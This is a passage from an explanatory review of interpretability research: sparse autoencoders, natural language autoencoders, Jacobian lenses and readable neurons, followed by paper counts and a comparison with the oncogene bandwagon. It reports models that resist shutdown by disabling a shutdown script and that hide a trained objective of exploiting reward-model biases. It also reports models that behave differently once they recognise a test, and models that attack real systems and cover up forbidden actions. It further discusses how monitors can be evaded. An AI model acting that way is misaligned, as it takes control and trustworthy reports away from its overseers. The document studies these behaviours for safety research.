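In every task so far, the researchers had already chosen a concept, which favours supervised methods because they can be trained directly on it. The 2025 paper *Position* argues that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. The DeepMind team's linear probe for harmful intent scored so well that the score gave the team no reason to look for the question marks in the data. The team doubted that it would have noticed the problem without SAEs unless it had read through the prompts.

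Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that, in a data set for telling human writing from a chatbot's, one of the best latents responded mainly to punctuation. The chatbot's texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. In a widely used collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found a latent that differed from some of the labels, apparently because those labels were wrong. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted the official label in 25% of cases. On these mislabelled sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

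Kantamneni and colleagues could reach the same conclusions without SAEs, though. They ran the ordinary probe for chatbot writing on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. SAEs were still more convenient, because public websites already list what each latent responds to. They may also reveal more, since an SAE can show separately several properties of the data that a probe blends into one direction. But the team had already used SAEs to find these problems before trying other methods, so its tests don't show whether someone with only a probe would have thought to look for them.

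Both groups also list successes by other researchers. Some used SAEs to find and remove a bias in a classifier, some to identify undesirable features in a model of human preferences, and others to suggest hypotheses about collections of text. SAEs also beat the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for searching text) when there was little labelled data. Smith and colleagues consider the few successes with clear baselines somewhat contrived, because a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE easily captures.

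The best-known example for alignment is an audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed the reward models in its training would rate highly. Four teams who didn't know this then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The audit shows that SAEs can contribute to a realistic investigation, but it doesn't show how much they added, because the teams had several tools at once.

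### DeepMind's decision and the surviving hopes

After its tests, the DeepMind team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results alone would not have been enough to change course. They also considered the negative results on other kinds of probing, unlearning and steering, and how few successes there had been. They reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where SAEs beat the baselines should not be so hard to find. They speculated that interpretability researchers had invested too much in SAEs, but they did not call SAEs useless and planned to keep them as a tool.

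The evidence behind this decision was less independent than it looks. Arthur Conmy worked on both the unlearning study and the DeepMind tests, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both the DeepMind tests and the study with 113 data sets. But all three had helped to develop SAEs, so they had reason to hope for better results. AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford.

Enumerative safety has fared worst of the early hopes. It needs a complete list of features, but SAEs lose information that matters for detecting harm and miss most rare features in artificial data. Chanin also cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. Little evidence supports the hope that SAEs would give developers better detectors or finer control than existing methods. Linear probes are better for detecting a known property,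 and prompting is still better for getting a concept into a reply.

The claim that many latents have a recognisable meaning and affect behaviour accordingly has held up better. Steering with the Stack Exchange tags supports it with evidence that doesn't depend on label scores alone. But this evidence covers only selected latents, and a readable label alone doesn't show that a latent is important in the model's computation.

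SAEs are most promising for discovery, because they can suggest properties that nobody has thought to label. So far the evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and simpler methods could reproduce some of them afterwards. A stronger test would give several teams the same unfamiliar model or data set, let only some of them use SAEs, and count the real problems each team finds in a fixed time.

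## Laboratories change course and new methods spread, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its larger ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks, nine months after giving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority. Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, driven less than DeepMind's by disappointment with earlier methods and more by new needs. Meanwhile, several new ways of reading a model's activations and neurons attracted attention.

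### DeepMind's pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team now chooses its work. Researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). They then look for a task on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. The team calls this a "proxy task", but says it is extremely similar to a downstream task. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and develop new ones only if those fail.

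The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector representing the idea of being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not work better. Google DeepMind notes that the vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it, but doubts that this happened here.

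The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make any activation readable, because nobody knew how much a slightly lower reconstruction error mattered. It learned far more from the negative results on probing and unlearning. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, still called SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting explanations that researchers didn't expect.

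Interpretability research also faced obstacles unrelated to SAEs. If researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret. Newer models write long chains of reasoning and use tools, and most interpretability techniques work poorly on both.

But newer models also let the team study behaviour that researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising tests, exploiting flaws in training rewards and sometimes resisting shutdown. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt said that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so the team never needed to look at its activations. Palisade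 Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

Introducing an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead. Readers of the DeepMind team's post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, disagreed about whether that was a loss. One objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Members of the team disagree about how much undirected research to do, but they think the field already has more than enough because researchers enjoy it.

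The team's evidence against SAEs is much stronger than its evidence against the wider ambition of explaining a whole network. Poor results from one method don't show that every method would fail, and the team says it can't rule out that one could succeed.

### Anthropic's new priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to break networks into understandable components and explain how these work together. Over the previous year it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise.

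Laboratories changed course mostly because they had new needs. Anthropic's models and others had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Developers had to find out why and explain it to the public. These investigations often depend on learning what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Models' written reasoning was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore thinks monitoring activations directly has become more urgent. These changes partly undercut DeepMind's advice from a year earlier. Reading the reasoning worked well for Gemini's shutdown problem, but it misses any reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

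Disappointment also influenced Anthropic, because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult to produce. Tools that translate activations into text looked more tractable, and Anthropic already bases monitors on them, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The announcement was also not a complete break with earlier work. By late 2025, DeepMind was already citing Lindsey's small team as an example of successful pragmatic work, although that team preferred to explore freely and look for an objective test only at the end.

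### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's 2024 paper on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the original ambition of full understanding a few days after DeepMind's post. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), he compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, but together they may be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which quickly reveals assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks such understanding would help researchers tell whether a model is scheming, which is hard to judge from behaviour alone. He also expects it to carry over better to future systems, because someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of when it will stop working.

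He also argues that the field can measure its progress. Researchers can look for a circuit, a small set of a network's parts that is enough to produce some behaviour, and test it by replacing everything else in the network with average values. In 2022, researchers explained how a model picks the right name in sentences like the one about Alice, Bob and the snack. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao's team at OpenAI can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and its test uses averages over all kinds of text instead of only similar sentences.

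This is a large improvement, but the 2022 team explained an existing network, whereas Gao's team trained new ones to be easier to understand. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks had the same limitation. Gao guesses that his team's techniques can be extended to existing models, but acknowledges that the approach can't by itself scale to the largest ones. He hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, as a step towards larger ones. He also says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. That leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but full understanding is still far away.

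One critic in the comments doubted that fully understanding a large model makes sense as a goal, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might change the answer. A supporter, responding to a different worry, argued that training a model against a detector also rewards it for evading the detector, which limits how much developers can rely on simple monitors. Someone who understood the cause of bad behaviour could correct it directly. That is a good reason to keep some people working on full understanding, though it doesn't show that they will succeed in time.

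### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the latents of an SAE with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

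‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, with the description as input and the activation as the target. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because the descriptions it writes are made of separate words, which can't be adjusted by tiny amounts. The more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from a description, the higher the verbaliser's reward.

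Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the share of variation explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the share is 0.7. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require readable text, so the two models could invent a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. Penalising the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point also helped keep the text readable. To check for a hidden code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became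 only slightly worse, so most of the information was evidently in the ordinary meaning of the text. The summaries may still have introduced biases, because they taught the verbaliser what a description of a model's thoughts should look like.

On tasks with known answers, descriptions also became more informative during training, although some gains were small. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. These tests can't show that NLAs are better than existing methods, because a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

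The most useful demonstration involved a real fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. This led the team to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The team could easily have searched for such examples without the NLA, but its descriptions gave them the idea to look.

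Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions match something that affects behaviour. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. This made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd lines.

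### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

For a direct comparison with other tools, the team used the same kind of audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues had run in 2025. They audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide it. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

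| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause | No reliable improvement |
| Only the text containing the invented documents | No benefit over search | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

The result without any training data is the most impressive, since earlier tools had not reliably managed it. Outside auditors would often lack that data. The NLA had trained only on general text, but its descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases and sometimes even the Oxford study. However, both of its parts started as copies of the target model, which had been trained on the invented documents, while the SAE started without that information. This advantage is fair, because a company could do the same in a real audit, but it means the test compares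 two complete methods, not just two ways of presenting the same information.

Search was still a strong baseline. Agents that could search only the text containing the invented documents did better than agents that could search everything, because agents with full access mostly looked at later stages of training, which didn't include the documents. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

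The choice of layer is a more serious limitation. The team read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the position used in the paper's main evaluations, produced text that mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The success rates also come from one type of deliberately corrupted model, and the team changed the scoring rules to credit evidence from a model's internals. That change seems reasonable, but it favours tools that provide such evidence.

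NLAs also helped detect when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. The team read descriptions at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's replies and flagged a reply if any description referred to being tested. They flagged more than 5% of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

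The rate also moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model or made the prompts more realistic. On a blackmail scenario, however, the NLA showed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because 50 positions cover only a small part of a long reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might do the same job, or that asking the model afterwards might. A linear probe would take much less compute.

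### The risk of fluent but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean history, a description might name a king or a book that the passage never mentions. General statements about the topic were more often right than specific details, and true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions at several nearby words. The rate of false statements hardly changed during training, even though reconstruction improved. Removing a false statement from a description tended to harm reconstruction less than removing a true one, but the difference was too inconsistent to identify whether a single statement was false.

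Readers can check statements about the input against the text, but not a statement such as "the model suspects a test", which fluent language makes easy to believe. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might work out a plausible thought from a few clues in the activation, whether or not the original model had that thought. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay critical of DeepMind's approach, argues that NLAs fail both as a way of understanding models and as a practical tool, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts that people want to monitor.

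The first part of this criticism is right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree with it. The audit counts against the second part, since agents with an NLA found the true cause. It seems safest to use NLAs as the team recommends, to suggest explanations that researchers then test in other ways. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator that returned 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. The team checked this explanation with attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features affect an output, and the graphs supported it. SAEs were therefore useful for checking NLAs, even though NLAs had done better in the audit.

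Computing requirements also limit monitoring. Describing every word of a 10,000-token conversation would take about 5 million tokens of text, so developers can apply NLAs only to selected passages. Training also takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Others are already building on the method. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a version that would describe what happens between two layers, not just what one activation contains.

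### Activation oracles

Adam Karvonen and colleagues gave the name "activation oracles" to models that answer questions about activations, such as "Is the model aware that it is being tested?" Researchers train an oracle on examples with known answers, such as activations from a conversation in which the assistant was told to talk about quantum mechanics. An oracle is more convenient than an NLA for someone who knows what to ask. But researchers can train it only on questions they can already answer, and have to hope that it generalises to others. Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to avoid the same problem with probes.

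Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA's verbaliser makes a good starting point for an oracle. It did better than a model with no practice in reading activations, but a much simpler training task called PastLens was often about as good and took less compute. In PastLens, the model reproduces up to 50 tokens that came before the activation. More reinforcement learning didn't consistently help the NLA versions. The compute-intensive part of NLA training has therefore not shown a clear benefit over PastLens for building oracles.

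The oracles also had problems. Rewording a question could change their scores by 10 percentage points, and they confidently made up answers. The question makes this worse by suggesting a plausible answer. If an NLA mentions Russian without being asked about languages, that is better evidence than an oracle answering "yes" when asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian. These oracles were trained on one narrow set of questions, so better training might make them more reliable.

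### The Jacobian lens and its successors

In July 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a way to read activations that produces less text. It builds on an older method, the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activation as if it came from the last layer and converts it into scores for words. This works badly when later layers move the information into other directions. Suppose the activation is (2, 0), and in the last layer the first number represents "table" and the second represents "spider". The logit lens returns "table", but if later layers usually move the first number into the second position, the right reading is "spider".

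The J-lens estimates this movement with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number at the end of the network changes when each number at the middle layer changes slightly. Its entries depend on the text, so researchers average the matrix over many positions in many texts:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Researchers multiply an activation by J, apply the network's final normalisation and convert the result into word scores. According to Anthropic, the words often name concepts the model is using in its reasoning, and are not simply copies of the input or predictions of the next word.

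Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these representations to the small part of brain activity that people can report and use deliberately. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the comparison in terms of the neuroscientific theory that inspired it. They had exchanged questions with Lindsey, and Anthropic revised its paper partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, says that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences, though the lens could be a useful tool either way.

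Improvements followed within months. A simple average gives every position the same weight, although some positions produce very noisy gradients. If nine positions give a value of 1 for a matrix entry and the tenth gives −40, the average is −3.1, which has the wrong sign for nine of the ten. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it is no harder to use than the original.

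The J++ lens also includes a change from another variant, the R-lens, which computes the Jacobian with layer-wise relevance propagation. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation had failed the weight-randomisation check for saliency maps, so the same check would be a natural test for these lenses.

Across their evaluations, Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors, the J-lens and the R-lens. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments from a lab meeting. The comparison doesn't show that any of the three lenses beats a linear probe or an NLA at a safety task. Anthropic also asked an outside researcher to publicly review the original paper. Under *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, one commenter concluded that the readings don't hallucinate but are "not yet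 proven better than word counter". That baseline matters because word counts had already come close to SAEs at detecting concepts on AxBench.

### Neurons that may already be readable

SAEs, NLAs and lenses all try to make activations readable by converting them into something else. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conversion may be unnecessary. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons in modern networks already have one understandable function, and that researchers misread the evidence for superposition.

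Some of that evidence was Cammarata's own. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published example.

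He also trained a version of InceptionV1 with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. When he retrained the original architecture, its late layers were still hard to interpret, so better tools for looking at neurons can't explain the whole difference. Smaller versions of the new network also kept unrelated things in separate neurons, but used one neuron for many kinds of car where larger versions had several. This is good evidence that architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that classifier, although people still had to judge what counts as easy to interpret.

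The evidence for language models is less controlled. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He counts a neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their one-layer model an interpretability score of 0, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

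He explains many apparently mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata says so, and added an overall figure mainly because early readers wanted one. The language models and tools also differ from those of 2023, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from neurons becoming more readable. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found SAE latents easier to interpret than neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, already a large model. In a stronger comparison, raters would score neurons and latents from the same modern network without knowing which were which,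 and a network with random weights would be included.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a companion post from Goodfire, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raises its loss by only 2.9%. This type of model uses only some groups of its neurons for each word. The post also reports that most neurons respond in one kind of context for one reason, and that written explanations of neurons can predict when those neurons activate.

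The small rise in loss may be more harmful than it sounds. If a tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by about a tenth, a rise of 2.9% is equivalent to losing almost half the compute. That is still much less damage than SAEs typically caused, but it shows that the weak activations have some effect.

Goodfire's work attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the research during talks about acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it.

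Testingthewaters praised the work but asked which texts Goodfire had used, since safety researchers mainly need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The commenter suggested testing neurons on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The commenter also proposed checking whether explanations based on neurons predict a model's behaviour better than the simple baseline of reading the prompt.

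## How much research effort moved, and why

If Goodfire's claims about readable neurons start another wave, it will be hard to measure, because nobody records which method each alignment researcher works on. The closest substitute is counting papers.

A 2026 count covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes, roughly AI safety, reliability, ethics and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. The largest area of these was interpretability, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457.

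In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro did a similar count of 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, using the same three conferences, a fourth general one, three on language processing and three on ethics. They identified 2,182 safety papers, which they needed to test their main argument that safety research ignores harm to Black people.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences (share of all papers) | Safety papers at ten conferences (share of all papers) |
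|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not counted |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not counted |

The two counts found very similar shares, but they are not very independent, because both used DeepSeek models to sort papers by title and abstract into almost the same four classes. Silva and Oduro repeated their classification on samples with Google's Gemma 4. The two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether the paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but for only 85% on whether safety or ethics was one of its main goals.

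In both counts, the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. No single method can explain this growth. According to Silva and Oduro, the number of papers on attacking, training and guarding language models rose as companies released chatbots, and over the whole period it grew faster than the number of papers on interpretability.

### Why the counts disagree about the early years

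Adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022 in the count of three conferences. Interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva and Oduro's count, however, interpretability already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020, and its share fell to 33% by 2025.

Definitions probably explain much of the difference between the two counts. Silva and Oduro count robustness research as safety when it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability when it concerns image classifiers, as most early robustness research did. They count interpretability research as safety even when it studies toy models, as long as it offers general insight. Both rules raise interpretability's share of early safety papers. The other count seems to be based on a different definition, since robustness makes up 13% of its safety papers, compared with 6%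 of Silva and Oduro's. They also included language-processing conferences, which may have added some early interpretability papers.

With so few papers, small differences like these matter a lot. The 56% in 2020 is about 19 of 34 papers. If the model had also counted 20 papers on robust image classifiers, the share would have been 35% and robustness would have been the largest area. Silva and Oduro mark any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable.

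The later fall in interpretability's share is more reliable, but the number of interpretability papers grew more than twentyfold over the same period, so the fall doesn't mean that researchers left. In 2025 the share was 32.5%, or about 417 of 1,282 papers.

Much broader counts show slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research publications, lists 11,829 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author in the United States, which it says is 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, roughly 60 times as many as Silva and Oduro found for 2020 to 2024. American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%, whereas the count of three conferences rose from 9 papers to 370. The fastest growth is therefore specific to narrowly defined safety research, which started from almost nothing.

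### Counts for single methods

Searching academic databases for a method's name is a poor way to measure a wave. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science, a large database of academic papers, for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 papers from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. These counts are far too low, because much of the research appeared on blogs and forums that the database doesn't cover, and many researchers don't use the term. Their search of PubMed, a medical database, returned mostly irrelevant papers about mechanisms in medicine, including a study of brain tumours.

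*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figure for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It reviews 138 studies, covering language processing and a few extensions to speech and images, so the total for all fields must be higher. Most of the studies it discusses are dated 2025 or 2026. Some of these dates are too late (Gao and colleagues' June 2024 paper is listed under 2025), but a good deal of the work clearly came after Google DeepMind deprioritized SAEs in March 2025.

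Some of this work is outside alignment research. One study that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe uses an SAE to remove traces of a text's language, so that a search engine can match documents in different languages by meaning. Others use SAEs to sort documents by topic. A method can keep spreading in this way after some alignment researchers have lost interest in it.

The evidence for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) is less complete. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* cites four papers on time series from May and June 2024, within about two months of the original KAN paper, and new variants from as late as April 2026. By November 2024, *A Survey on Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* cited versions for molecules, heart disease and quantum computing. These lists show that researchers took up KANs quickly and kept working on them, but not how many papers appeared each year.

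Nobody seems to have published a yearly count for influence functions either. A simple search would be misleading because statisticians have used the same term since the 1970s. It is also unknown how many alignment researchers worked on any of the three methods at its peak, or what they would have done otherwise.

### New arrivals and people who switched

A wave can grow because people leave other work or because new people arrive. For AI safety as a whole, most of the growth came from new arrivals. The count of papers at three conferences included a search for links to known safety organisations, fellowships and funders. The search found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that could be checked from 2026. It probably missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which is too few to change this conclusion. Established safety groups published more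 each year, but researchers outside them contributed most of the increase.

Smaller areas did not necessarily lose people either. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to have goals and make decisions, had 6 papers in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that it "almost disappeared", but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total grew from 34 to 1,282. Ethics research wasn't squeezed out of the conferences, as its papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

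An older wave in cancer research took money from other work. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), the sociologist Joan Fujimura followed American scientists as they took up oncogenes, normal genes that can change and cause cancer. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Part of this rise may be relabelling, because the agency only created the category in 1983. The National Cancer Institute expected hardly any budget increase, and it had cut chemotherapy research by about 30% in six years. Its director, Vincent DeVita, said some of that research was no longer needed.

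An AI company's interpretability team is in a similar position to the cancer institute, because it can't add staff quickly. While DeepMind's team worked on SAEs in 2024, it had less time for probes or for studying models' written reasoning. The team later suspected that the whole field had put too much effort into SAEs. That may be right, but we can't tell from the published counts, because they don't show what work researchers gave up.

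### A theory with easy tools

Fujimura explains the rush to oncogenes by what she calls a package, a theory joined to standard tools for testing it. The theory was that many kinds of cancer had a common cause in the genes. The tools came from recombinant DNA technology, which let scientists cut, copy and move genes. These techniques took great skill in the 1970s, but by 1982 there were manuals with step-by-step recipes, and scientists could order the materials by post. One laboratory had so many requests for its oncogene probes (pieces of DNA for finding a gene) that a technician worked full-time sending them out. The laboratory eventually handed the stock to a non-profit collection.

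The package gave people what Fujimura calls "doable" problems. A scientist in an oncogene laboratory told her that the obvious next steps were to identify the protein, clone its gene and sequence it. He said funders would always pay for sequencing, which might not solve cancer but would yield some information. A graduate student who had switched from immunology recalled his professor telling him that the funding was there and he should go for it. Fujimura argues that by 1984 people were joining mainly because so many others had.

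SAEs came in a similar package. The superposition hypothesis explained why neurons were hard to interpret, and SAEs offered a standard way to separate the features. Anyone could then choose a model and a layer, train an SAE and look for interesting latents. OpenAI's released code and DeepMind's free Gemma Scope collection removed most of the remaining work, much as the non-profit collection did for oncogene probes. KANs also combined a theorem with a ready recipe, which was to replace the multilayer perceptron in any task with a KAN. They spread rapidly to research on heart disease and time series, as we would expect from Fujimura's account.

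Influence functions had a theory but no convenient tool for applying them to language models. Interest in them revived only after Grosse and colleagues made EK-FAC work at scale in 2023. The comparison supports Fujimura's emphasis on tools. However, she studied one bandwagon that succeeded, not packages that nobody wanted, and she leaves open whether other bandwagons work the same way.

The metrics made small projects even easier. A new SAE design could look like progress if it slightly improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. Safety research in general relies heavily on automated metrics. Silva and Oduro found them in 94% of safety papers, and found studies of people in about 1%.

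A package can also appeal to people outside the field. DeVita told Fujimura that members of Congress would fall asleep if he tried to explain molecular genetics, but that he got their attention by telling them they had genes inside them that could cause cancer. Anthropic's version of Claude that said it was a bridge was similarly easy to grasp. Leading laboratories also influence how others work. DeepMind's researchers kept a flawed measure of lost performance when testing their Gated SAEs, mainly because Anthropic had used it.

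None of this shows that a popular theory is false. The basic claim about oncogenes held up, and doctors now treat some cancers with drugs that block the proteins these genes make. Information theory, the mathematics of sending messages reliably, also held up after its wave of enthusiasm. Its founder, Claude Shannon, warned in 1956 that it "has certainly been sold, if not oversold". Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* recounts that Shannon thought people gave the theory more importance than its accomplishments justified, and that it was not necessarily relevant to psychology or economics. He objected to how people used the theory, not to the mathematics. KANs have a similar problem, since they fit formulas well but have shown no clear advantage in language models.

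### Short deadlines and easy problems

Young scientists have a particular reason to join a wave. A senior researcher told Fujimura that new assistant professors need preliminary results to win a grant, and a grant to keep their jobs. They therefore avoid fundamental problems and add one small piece to a crowded field. Most oncogene researchers published between 2 and 15 articles a year.

Short alignment fellowships such as MATS leave even less time, yet their fellows produce a noticeable part of the literature. In the count of three conferences, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any other organisation, although Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107. A fellow who starts with a public collection of SAEs can have a result within weeks, while starting with a new theory of goals may produce no results by the end of the fellowship.

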